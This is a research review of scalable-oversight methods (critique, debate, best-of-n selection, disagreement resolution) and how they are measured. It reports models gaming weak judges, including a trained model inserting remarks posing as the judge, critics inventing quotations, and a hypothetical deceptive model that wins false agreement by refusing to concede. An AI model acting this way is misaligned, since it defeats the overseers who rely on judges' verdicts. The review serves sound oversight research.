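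Michael seems to describe the format correctly, and that format limits what the experiment can show about safety. The results are good evidence that a weak judge can grade answers better with help from a capable critic that is trying to be accurate. They provide little evidence about a critic that tries to mislead the judge, and judges did poorly when the critic was honestly mistaken, which is not reassuring. Testing critique-assisted evaluation doesn't require an adversary, though, and the experiment is the clearest evidence so far that a critique can improve a judge's verdicts as well as the list of flaws the judge finds.

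## Critique and rebuttal when answers are selected to please the judge

In the main experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer wrote one answer to each problem and was not rewarded for fooling the judge. In training, developers would reinforce whichever answers the judge scored highest, including wrong ones. A judge that labels ordinary answers well could therefore do badly once the proposer has been trained on that judge's scores.

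In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a team at Arcadia Impact in London, imitated this pressure without any training. They had a model write many answers to each question and calculated which ones a weak judge would favour when it decided alone, after a critique, or after a critique and a rebuttal. They scored each format by how often the favoured answer was correct, because training would push the proposer towards answers the judge favours. Saunders and colleagues had tried a small version of this, sampling two summaries and keeping the one with the less serious critique.

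### Fifty answers to every question

The method builds a tree of possible debates for each question:

1. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main results, writes 50 answers.
2. A critic, the same model, writes 50 critiques of each answer. Its instructions forbid it to concede, even when the answer is right.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals of each critique, and it may not concede either.
4. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B in the main results, reads each branch and says in one word whether the answer is correct. Its score for the branch is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no", worked out with the formula that Saunders and colleagues used.
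5. The researchers work back from the ends of the branches to a score for each answer, then calculate which answer selection would favour.

A full tree has 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 branches and cost about $500 per question to generate.

The last step uses best-of-N selection, but the researchers don't need to draw any samples. They rank the N answers by score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If someone drew n answers at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the best, the answer ranked r would survive with probability

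(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below it. With one draw, each of the 50 answers has a 2% chance of being selected. The top answer's chance rises to 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty, so the researchers can increase the pressure on the proposer just by raising n.

They can do the same for the critic, with the ranking reversed because the critic's task is to lower the answer's score. With n = 1 the critic is unoptimised, so every critique counts equally and the answer's score is the average over all 50 critiques.

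### Two programs, two critiques each

Suppose the pool holds two versions of the binary search program. Program A contains the overflow. Program B is correct but looks odd. These are invented scores from the judge:

| | Judge alone | First critique | Second critique | Average of the two | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.90: terse variable names | 0.20: line 4 overflows | 0.55 | 0.20 |
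| B (right) | 0.70 | 0.55: skips the last element (untrue) | 0.45: the loop never ends (untrue) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Without critiques, the judge prefers A. It still narrowly prefers A when both critiques count equally, because the complaint about variable names doesn't lower A's score. But if the critic always uses its most damaging critique, B wins by 0.45 to 0.20.

With best-of-two selection, the formula gives the higher-scoring program a 75% chance of being chosen. Without a critic, the judge scores the incorrect program, A, higher. Selection then produces the correct program, B, only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick, even though the judge's average score rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If the critic also gets best-of-two selection, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.475, so selection produces B 75% of the time.

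Judge accuracy would not show any of this. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepts both programs on its own and rejects both after the worst critiques, so its accuracy is 50% in both cases. Selection only needs the right answer to score higher than the wrong one, so a judge with poor accuracy can still steer a proposer toward right answers.

### What selection did to accuracy

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles; and miniF2F, which asks for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them. Hidden tests, answer grids and the Lean checker determined which answers were correct, and the judge saw none of these.

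| Questions | Selecting against the judge alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Win rate up, accuracy down | Win rate down, accuracy up | Accuracy up further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy up by about 20 points | Accuracy up | Accuracy up further |
| Lean proofs | Signs of over-fitting to the judge | Win rate down, accuracy up | Win rate up, accuracy down |

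The win rate is the judge's average score for the selected answers. On programming questions, when the judge worked alone, selecting answers more strongly for its score produced programs that it scored higher but that worked less often. When the judge also had a critique, stronger selection produced programs that worked more often.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem with a different setup. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself. Picking the judge's favourite of the 16 instead of a random one raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat here instead of falling, but a developer watching the judge's scores would have seen a large improvement in both cases.

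Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own solution before assessing the program. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, this cut the gap between approval and true success from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew because most of its own solutions were wrong. So the remedy is least useful when the judge can't solve the problem, which is when critiques from a stronger model are meant to help.

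The Lean result weakens the case for rebuttals. One possible explanation is that a defence of a Lean proof consists largely of claims about what a command does or whether a theorem exists in the library, and a judge that can't run Lean has to take these on trust. The proposer was prompted to answer doubts about a theorem by stating its actual name and form, but a wrong name or form can easily sound convincing.

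To check whether extra computation explained the gains, the researchers had the proposer write new answers with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, then used the judge alone to select among them. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Even with the longer thinking, selection over-fitted to the judge in two of the three domains.

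This control matches the length of one debate, but each answer's score drew on 50 critiques and up to 1,000 rebuttals, so the debate formats still used far more computation in total. The control shows that a single longer answer would not do as well on code and puzzles, but it doesn't show how debate compares with other uses of the same total computation.

### A critic that tries harder

Selecting the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals made no detectable difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. In the real data, the average over an ordinary prompted critic's attempts was usually enough, unlike in the invented example, where the outcome depended entirely on the most damaging critique.

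A commenter who followed up the result compared two uses for the same extra critiques: averaging the judge's scores over them, or keeping only the strongest. Averaging had a large effect, while keeping the strongest added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. The "unoptimised" critic in these results is an average over many critiques, so a single critique, which Elasky and colleagues suggest as a way to save money, may not match its results.

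The null result is also only weak evidence that optimising the critic is useless. With only ten programming questions, a complete reversal on one would move the average by 10 points. Stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier, because a few critiques then receive most of the weight. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether optimising the critic helps, does nothing or does harm.

The results for individual questions suggest that stronger selection of critiques helps only when the critic can find a counterexample. It helped on five programming questions, where the winning critiques included an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selection reduced accuracy.

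One of the helpful critiques contained a wrong calculation. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample given. A weak critique, based on several small cases, concluded that the formula fitted them "accidentally", and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. A strong critique used the case of a centre with two neighbours, where it claimed the formula gives 6 and the correct answer is 4, and the score fell to zero. The formula does give 6, but the correct answer is 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one step and getting from there to the other takes four on average. The judge rejected a bad program because of a mistaken calculation, which it had no room to check because its verdict was limited to one word.

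### Selection compared with training

Training can teach a model to write new answers, while best-of-N only chooses among those it already writes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI model.) In the baseline, the model earned reward for answers the judge accepted. In debate, the same model also learned to act as the critic, and in that role it earned more reward when the judge rejected the answer.

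Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. A sample of 50 answers from an untrained model would probably contain few such remarks.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct final answers directly. Debate's two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy held up after its peak under debate but fell in the baseline, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

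In preliminary runs, untrained critics did no better than the baseline. This appears to be the opposite of what Arcadia Alignment found, where a fixed critic supplied nearly all of the benefit. A plausible reason is that a proposer in training has many steps to learn what a fixed critic misses, while selection from 50 answers gives far less opportunity for this. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted one.

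Before Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, training led the critic to write longer and longer attacks, and it won almost every debate whether or not the answer was right. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Why a rebuttal might matter here

On the programming and ARC tasks, a rebuttal raised the accuracy of the selected answer. Elasky and colleagues had found that later speeches rarely changed a verdict on similar tasks, but the two results are compatible.

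Their critic could agree with the proposer and usually did, which left little to rebut. The critic in the Arcadia study attacks every answer, so correct answers receive false objections that need rebutting. In the binary search example, suppose rebuttals raise program B's two scores to 0.80 and 0.75 but leave program A's unchanged, because nobody can refute the overflow. B then wins with an average of 0.775 to A's 0.55, without any selection of critiques.

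Selection also responds to changes in the judge's score that are too small to alter a verdict. If a rebuttal raises a correct answer's score from 0.60 to 0.70, the judge calls the answer correct both times. But it now scores higher than a wrong answer at 0.65, so training would reinforce the correct answer instead of the wrong one.

Whether a rebuttal helps may also depend on the strength of the judge. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from a rebuttal in preliminary runs with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A rebuttal helped this weaker judge, bringing its accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a critique alone. However, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's answer, and the proposer replied in capitals and bold type.

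The Arcadia judge was similarly weak because it had to answer in a single word. But when the researchers let it reason first on the programming questions, the only considerable change was higher accuracy when there was no critic, so a weak judge can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also handicapped the debaters by turning off their hidden reasoning to save money. As a result, a critic often raised several mistaken objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could think first would probably make fewer false objections, leaving less for a rebuttal to correct.

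The sample is also narrow. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions drawn at random from those the model got right only some of the time. But the researchers did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts, and allowing the critic to concede might considerably change the value of a rebuttal.

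Arcadia Alignment plans to move to tasks that are harder to check, and is particularly interested in protocols that reward debaters for repeatedly splitting a problem into simpler subclaims. Such debates need more rounds, and each round multiplies the number of branches. One more round, with 20 replies per branch, would turn 50,000 branches into a million. At the same price per reply, the cost per question would rise from $500 to about $10,000.

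## Finding the point of disagreement instead of arguing a side

Neither the proposer nor the critic in Arcadia Alignment's experiment could concede, even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that allows concessions, called disagreement resolution, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models compare their answers, identify where they differ and may revise their answers, and then a weaker model judges. The judge's accuracy was 62.1% with this procedure and 49.2% with debate on the same questions.

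### How the procedure works

The procedure borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps two sides settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. It also borrows the idea of a crux, a claim you couldn't change your mind about without also changing your mind about the main question. In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) published a technique called double crux, in which two people look for a claim that is a crux for both of them.

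The models follow these steps:

1. Each model answers a multiple-choice question alone, with four or five steps of reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument, or calls it a tie.
3. Each keeps or changes its answer, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
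4. If the answers still differ, the models repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns in all.
5. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning, and may overrule the models even if they agree.

According to the abstract, models that can't agree isolate the crux of their dispute. The prompts have no separate step for this, though the lists of conflicts come closest. The missing step rarely mattered, because only 12 of 619 discussions ended in disagreement.

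The paper's example is a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. The solver must pick the correct intermediate result from five numbers. GPT-4o chose 6. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24.

In the first turn, GPT-4o switched from 6 to 3/7 and Claude switched from 3/7 to 6. In the second, both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, while Claude kept that answer and pointed out that GPT-4o's sum, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7. The judge accepted 3/7. But if Claude had stuck with 6 in the second turn, the models would have agreed on the wrong answer and the discussion would have ended there.

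The judge also got this question right after an ordinary debate, in which Claude made the same point about the missing number. So the example shows how the procedure works, but not that it is better than debate.

### What the 62.1% is being compared with

Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions on more than 100 subjects). The researchers kept only the questions that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly, which left 367 for the first pair and 253 for the second. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B were the judges. All of these models are well behind current ones.

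The headline figures are averages over the twelve combinations of model pair, question set and judge:

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Accuracy of the stronger model alone* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

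A judge working alone had to choose among all the options, while in the other formats it chose between two answers, one of them correct. Random guessing between the two would have scored 50%, so most of the rise from 19.6% to 62.1% could come from narrowing the choice. Debate did no better than random guessing, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

Double consultancy, here with five turns from each model and no replies, is a harder comparison. Disagreement resolution beat it by 5 points on average, but did 3 points worse with GPT-4o and Claude. Always believing the stronger model would have beaten every format on average, though an overseer might not know which model was stronger.

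To deal with that last problem, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each model was right about half the time. Always believing the same model would then score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% over the twelve combinations, and debate averaged 42%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the discussion itself helps.

The experiment had no condition with a single consultant or a single critique, so it can't show whether several turns of discussion are better than having one model check the other's answer once. It also didn't test having each model reconsider its answer alone. That may be a strong alternative, because *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that isolated self-correction did better than unguided debate between identical models.

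### Who decides the answer

When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two stronger models settle on the right answer. Replacing the judge made almost no difference, with averages of 62.2% for GPT-4o-mini as judge and 61.9% for Gemma.

Going by the paper's percentages, more than a third of the agreements were on a wrong answer, and the judge accepted nearly all of those too. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer to 64% of the questions in its set, but after the discussion with GPT-4o the judge was right on about 38%. Double consultancy scored about 57% on the same questions.

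Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer. Their figures give these rates:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether or not it had been right. Kimi was much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, and GLM was somewhat more likely to. That probably explains why the second pair did much better.

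The paper's own explanation is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches whether it is right. The researchers counted high confidence as a probability of 0.75 and squared its difference from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The four models scored 0.07 to 0.14 when right and 0.41 to 0.55 when wrong, so they rarely sounded much less confident when wrong than when right.

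Jiang and colleagues also prove that accuracy will be at least about 1 − 8β if the judge nearly always accepts an agreement, where β is that squared error. On their confidence scale, β is at least 0.0625, even for a perfect model. The guaranteed accuracy in this experiment is therefore at most about 50%, no better than a coin toss.

Stronger judges benefited less from disagreement resolution. With GPT-4 added as a judge for the first pair, the procedure beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges. A judge who can follow an argument may lose something useful when the debaters settle it first.

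None of the paper's extra tests removed a stage of the procedure, so they don't show what would happen if the models skipped the list of conflicts and simply read each other's reasoning and reconsidered. A commenter on *Double crux*, the LessWrong forum version of CFAR's post, similarly suspected that with people, looking for a crux might matter less than giving them something to do other than win.

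### How far this tests decomposition

Listing conflicts turns a large question into smaller ones. In the puzzle, the dispute came down to whether 3 × 7 + 3 uses all four numbers, which almost anyone can check. The models choose the parts by looking for disagreement, much as a debate follows one path through a tree of subclaims. A planned decomposition would instead cover everything the answer depends on.

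Planning matters most when both models make the same mistake. Suppose two models review the binary search program and neither notices the overflow. They have no disagreement to list, so line 4 never comes up. A judge working through the program line by line would at least ask about it. Jiang and colleagues couldn't observe this kind of failure because they removed every question on which the models initially agreed.

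The procedure also lacks the separation that defines factored decomposition. The models that made the original arguments settle each conflict themselves, with the whole question and both answers in view, and no rule combines the results. The judge's prompt, as printed, includes each model's final reasoning but not its list of conflicts.

Many of the conflicts were broad questions. In the puzzle, the first lists included items such as the "numerical approach to reach 24", which is close to the original question. Claude didn't list the rule about using all four numbers as a separate conflict until the last turn.

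So the experiment is at most a weak test of decomposition. A better test would send each conflict to a fresh copy of a model, without revealing which side had said what, then give the judge the replies. Comparing this with the current procedure would show whether narrowing the question helps when the original models don't also decide the outcome.

### When cooperative models agree on something false

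Telling models to seek the truth doesn't reliably lead them to it. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), groups of three small models read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. When models changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the harmful changes.

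A model may also give in to pressure while retaining the information that led it to the right answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models against scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Some models that yielded still internally represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. This held in all four models tested even when their earlier answer was hidden from them. When models agree, the judge can therefore miss a disagreement that would have been useful.

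One remedy is to let models cooperate without making them agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for detecting errors in GPT-4's responses. In competitive debate, the models tried to win. In consensus-seeking debate, they revised their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, each model defended an answer but had to acknowledge the other's good points and look for weaknesses in its own case, and the judge read the unresolved dispute.

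Collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate in repeated runs, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate. On contested cases, the consensus-seeking models settled on an answer largely regardless of whether it was correct, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the other study.

The scores need caution, because Chen and colleagues used F2, which gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. With precision P and recall R, it is 5PR / (4P + R). About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that called every response wrong would score

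(5 × 0.62 × 1) / (4 × 0.62 + 1) ≈ 0.89.

The collaborative format averaged 0.79 to 0.84 in those runs. Judges objecting more often may therefore explain much of its advantage over competitive debate.

Using two different models also mattered, because models that make the same mistakes are less able to correct each other. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 of one copy working alone, and its score fell to 0.74 when a weaker model was the judge.

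All of this concerns models that aim for the right answer. The more serious objection is that oversight may have to work on a deceptive model, and Julian Michael's complaint about the collaborative debates of Elasky and colleagues applies here too. Chen and colleagues prove that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but their proof assumes that the collaborating models gain by giving the judge new information about the right answer. An overseer doesn't know whether a model has that incentive.

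A deceptive model could exploit disagreement resolution just by refusing to change its mind. Suppose its honest partner starts with the right answer and gives it up 27% of the time at each turn, the rate for Kimi, the firmest of the four models. If the turns are independent, the chance of a false agreement within five turns is

1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 79%.

The judge would then almost certainly accept it. The figure is only an illustration, since a real partner might become more resistant after several turns. But in a debate, the honest model would have to keep objecting, and the judge would at least see the objection.

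Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they changed the instructions to one model at a time on 126 GPQA questions. In one version, they told the model to flatter its partner and win quick agreement to its own position. The judge got 85 or 86 right, compared with 85 under the normal instructions. Selecting the most persuasive of several messages also had little effect. These results are mildly reassuring about models that push their own position, but the researchers never told a model to deliberately defend a false answer.

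The paper doesn't answer the objection about deception. It acknowledges that models may fall into "agreement traps" that lead people to over-rely on the models, and it leaves collusion and sophisticated manipulation to future work. It also suggests testing a version with assigned positions. Giving one model a wrong answer and rewarding it for getting its partner to accept that answer would test the objection directly.

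## How differences of format affect the comparison

When researchers swap one format for another, they usually change other things too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, for example, debaters had to keep their first answers, while models using the new procedure could switch. The judge therefore read two opposing cases in debate but nearly always a single agreed answer under the new procedure. Any difference in accuracy could come from the style of discussion or from the number of answers left at the end.

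The table shows which formats the main experiments included. "Part" means that an experiment had only some features of the format.

| Study | Answers under review | Consultancy | Critique | Debate | Decomposition | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy, probability score |
| Khan and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy |
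| Arnesen and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Judge accuracy |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Yes | | Agent score difference |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Two, one from each model | Yes | | Yes | Part | Judge accuracy |
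| Saunders and colleagues | One summary | | Yes | | | Flaws found, ratings |
| McAleese and colleagues | One program | | Yes | | | Bugs caught, preferences |
| Wen and colleagues | Two responses | | Yes | | | Accuracy of the last answer |
| Ought | One claim | | | Part | Yes | Accuracy of the combined verdict |
| Wu and colleagues | One book summary | | | | Yes | Ratings |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | None in advance | | | | Yes | Model accuracy, faithfulness |
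| Akhter and colleagues | One rumour | | | | Yes | Macro-F1, balanced accuracy |
| Jain and colleagues | One sentence | | | Yes | Part | Judge accuracy, over-reliance |
| Recchia and colleagues | Two options | Yes | | Part | Part | Judge accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | One, from the proposer | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Macro-F1 |
| Arcadia Alignment | One at a time, from a pool of 50 | | Yes | Yes | | Accuracy of the selected answer |
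| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | One, from the model in training | | Yes | Part | | Accuracy of the trained model |

Only Elasky et al. and Arcadia Alignment included both critique and full debate. Ought compared a complete decomposition with something like a debate, but used no AI.

### Where the wrong answers come from

In a two-option experiment, the researchers choose the wrong answer, and their choice affects how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong option for each question. Kenton and colleagues generally picked one of the wrong options at random, which will sometimes produce an answer nobody would believe.

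Kenton and colleagues found that when consultants argued for a wrong answer, judges were less accurate if the consultant had chosen the answer than if researchers had assigned it. When consultants argued for the right answer, judges were about equally accurate in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas researchers assign wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. They also note that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may make them poor at defending a false answer on request.

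Assigning positions makes the consultant wrong more often but probably makes each wrong answer easier to spot. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers in both versions of consultancy. With assigned positions, half the answers are wrong and the judge catches 40% of those, for an accuracy of 65%. In open consultancy, the consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge catches only 20% of its mistakes, for an accuracy of 79%. Open consultancy scores 14 points higher even though the judge catches half as large a share of the errors.

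Debate doesn't have this problem in the same form, because in an assigned debate one debater always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Switching from assigned to open consultancy can therefore shrink or reverse debate's lead even if the debates stay the same.

### What the judge learns from the help

The formats also differ in how much new information the judge receives. Arguments about a story the judge cannot read provide new quotations from it, whereas a critique of a program the judge can already read adds reasoning but no hidden text.

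Decomposition withholds most of the material from whoever answers each part. If debate beat decomposition on hidden stories, the reason might be that debaters had quoted the right paragraph, while the person judging a part had never seen it. Giving people in both formats the same quotations would rule out that explanation, but it would also make the test less realistic, since choosing what to quote is part of a debater's job.

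The number of answers shown also matters, at least for people. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which contrasting explanations made people less likely to follow an AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their own debate condition had much the same effect compared with a single full explanation. If an experiment shows debate judges a case for each answer but shows critique judges only an objection, it will mix this effect with the effect of the objection itself.

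### When one of two answers must be right

Suppose a judge has to choose between two programs and knows that exactly one of them works. If a critic shows that the first program overflows on large arrays, the judge can choose the second without reading it. The critique therefore has the same effect as a debater's argument for the second program. Because the judge's probabilities for the two programs must sum to 1, if the first falls to 0.1, the second rises to 0.9.

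When a judge chooses between two answers, a sound critique of one is an argument for the other. Giving the judge a critique of each creates a one-turn debate in which each side only criticizes the other's answer. McAleese and colleagues came close to this when they showed contractors two solutions to a contest problem with a critique of each. The remaining differences from an ordinary debate are whether anyone replies and whether the critics are trying to win. An experiment with two options can test the effects of those differences, but it can't test critique as a kind of help separate from debate.

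For the same reason, a false objection does more harm when the judge is choosing between two programs. If a critic invents a bug in the working program, the judge has a reason to choose the broken one. A judge reviewing only the working program would reject it by mistake but wouldn't endorse anything worse.

A judge who chooses between two answers also doesn't have to decide how good an answer must be to accept it. In the invented example with two binary search programs, the most damaging critiques led the judge to reject both, but a judge forced to pick one would still have chosen the correct program. Two-option experiments can therefore make a judge who is much too strict or much too trusting look competent.

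Open-ended answers avoid these problems, because showing that one program is wrong no longer shows that another is right. But they also remove the rival answer that the second debater would defend if there were two options, so the researchers have to decide who disagrees with the proposer's program and about what.

They have tried several solutions, each of which changes the comparison:

- Arcadia Alignment told the critic to attack every answer, so right answers attract false objections.
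- Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and it usually did, so most of their debates contained no dispute.
- Two proposers can each defend their own answer, but both may be wrong. The researchers behind *When does debate help a weak judge?* abandoned this version because debaters had no reason to engage with each other when the judge scored each answer separately.
- Jiang and colleagues took answers from two models and kept only the questions that exactly one of them got right, which recreates the two-option problem.

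That last solution keeps only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If two models are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, that is 42% of questions. The solution discards the 49% that both get right, where the judge needs little help, and the 9% that both get wrong, where the judge needs the most help. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, so the share that both get wrong would be larger.

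### Two measures that pick different winners

Even with the same answers and the same kind of verdict, the choice of measure can decide which format looks better. Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, once with format A and once with format B:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
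| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 81% |

The judge's accuracy is higher with format A, but its macro-F1 and balanced accuracy are clearly higher with format B. With format A, the judge rejects only eight answers, six of which are wrong. Precision for wrong answers is therefore 6/8 and recall is 6/20, which gives an F1 score of 0.43. This weakness barely lowers accuracy because only a fifth of the answers are wrong. With format B, the judge catches ten more wrong answers but rejects twelve more right ones, so accuracy falls by two points.

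Which format is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Format A leads to 14 wrong acceptances and 2 wrong rejections, while format B leads to 4 wrong acceptances and 14 wrong rejections. Format B therefore does less harm overall if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If Elasky and colleagues are right about the damage that wrong acceptances do in training, format B is the better choice there. Someone who only wants a quick second opinion from a reliable chatbot might reasonably prefer format A.

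The comparison also depends on what share of the proposed answers are right. If the judge keeps accepting the same proportion of right answers and the same proportion of wrong ones, format A is more accurate only when more than about 77% of the answers are right. Switching to a stronger proposer could therefore reverse the ranking of the two formats, even if neither has become better or worse at exposing mistakes.

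They could also swap places if researchers moved from single answers to pairs. Suppose the judge gives each answer in a pair its own verdict, picks the one that passes, and guesses when both pass or both fail. If the judge rejects a share h of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, and the two verdicts are independent, the chance of picking the right answer is

½ + (h − f) / 2.

This is the same as balanced accuracy. On pairs, format A would score 64% and format B 81%, so A would go from leading by two points on single answers to trailing by 17. A judge who compared the two answers directly would probably do better with both formats, and the gap might be smaller.

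### Scoring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think these experiments should measure something else. If developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, what matters is whether a model earns more by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their measure, agent score difference (ASD), is

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₀),

where p₁ is the judge's probability for the true answer when a model argues for it, and p₀ is the judge's probability for the false answer when a model argues for that. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A score of zero means that honesty brings no advantage, and a negative score means that lying pays better.

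Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call it OpenTrust when the judge always believes whatever answer the model picks. This arrangement can score well on judge accuracy, but its ASD is zero because the judge would have believed the opposite answer just as readily.

ASD also removes the need to choose between assigned and open consultancy. Judge accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer, whereas ASD compares one conversation in which the consultant argues for the right answer with one in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, both conversations have the same transcript, so p₀ = 1 − p₁ and ASD measures how strongly the judge believes the right answer, much as an ordinary judge score would.

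Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from two Claude 3.5 models and DeepSeek-V3. A log score becomes infinite if the judge ever gives a probability of zero, so the researchers reported a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2:

| Format | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
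| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over the judge alone is modest. With squared errors, the ASD is 4p − 2 for both a simultaneous debate and the judge alone, where p is the average probability the judge gives to the right answer. The scores therefore correspond to average probabilities of about 0.81 without help and 0.85 or 0.86 after a simultaneous debate.

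Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. That may be true, but the prompts also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Models in debates and single arguments were told to defend their answer regardless of what they believed, but not that correctness didn't matter. Running consultancy and single arguments with the same prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the conversation.

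The judge's lack of a calculator probably had little effect on the results, because the model that wrote the wrong answers was told to prefer conceptual errors, which a calculator does little to expose. The reason for this instruction was that debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic mistakes.

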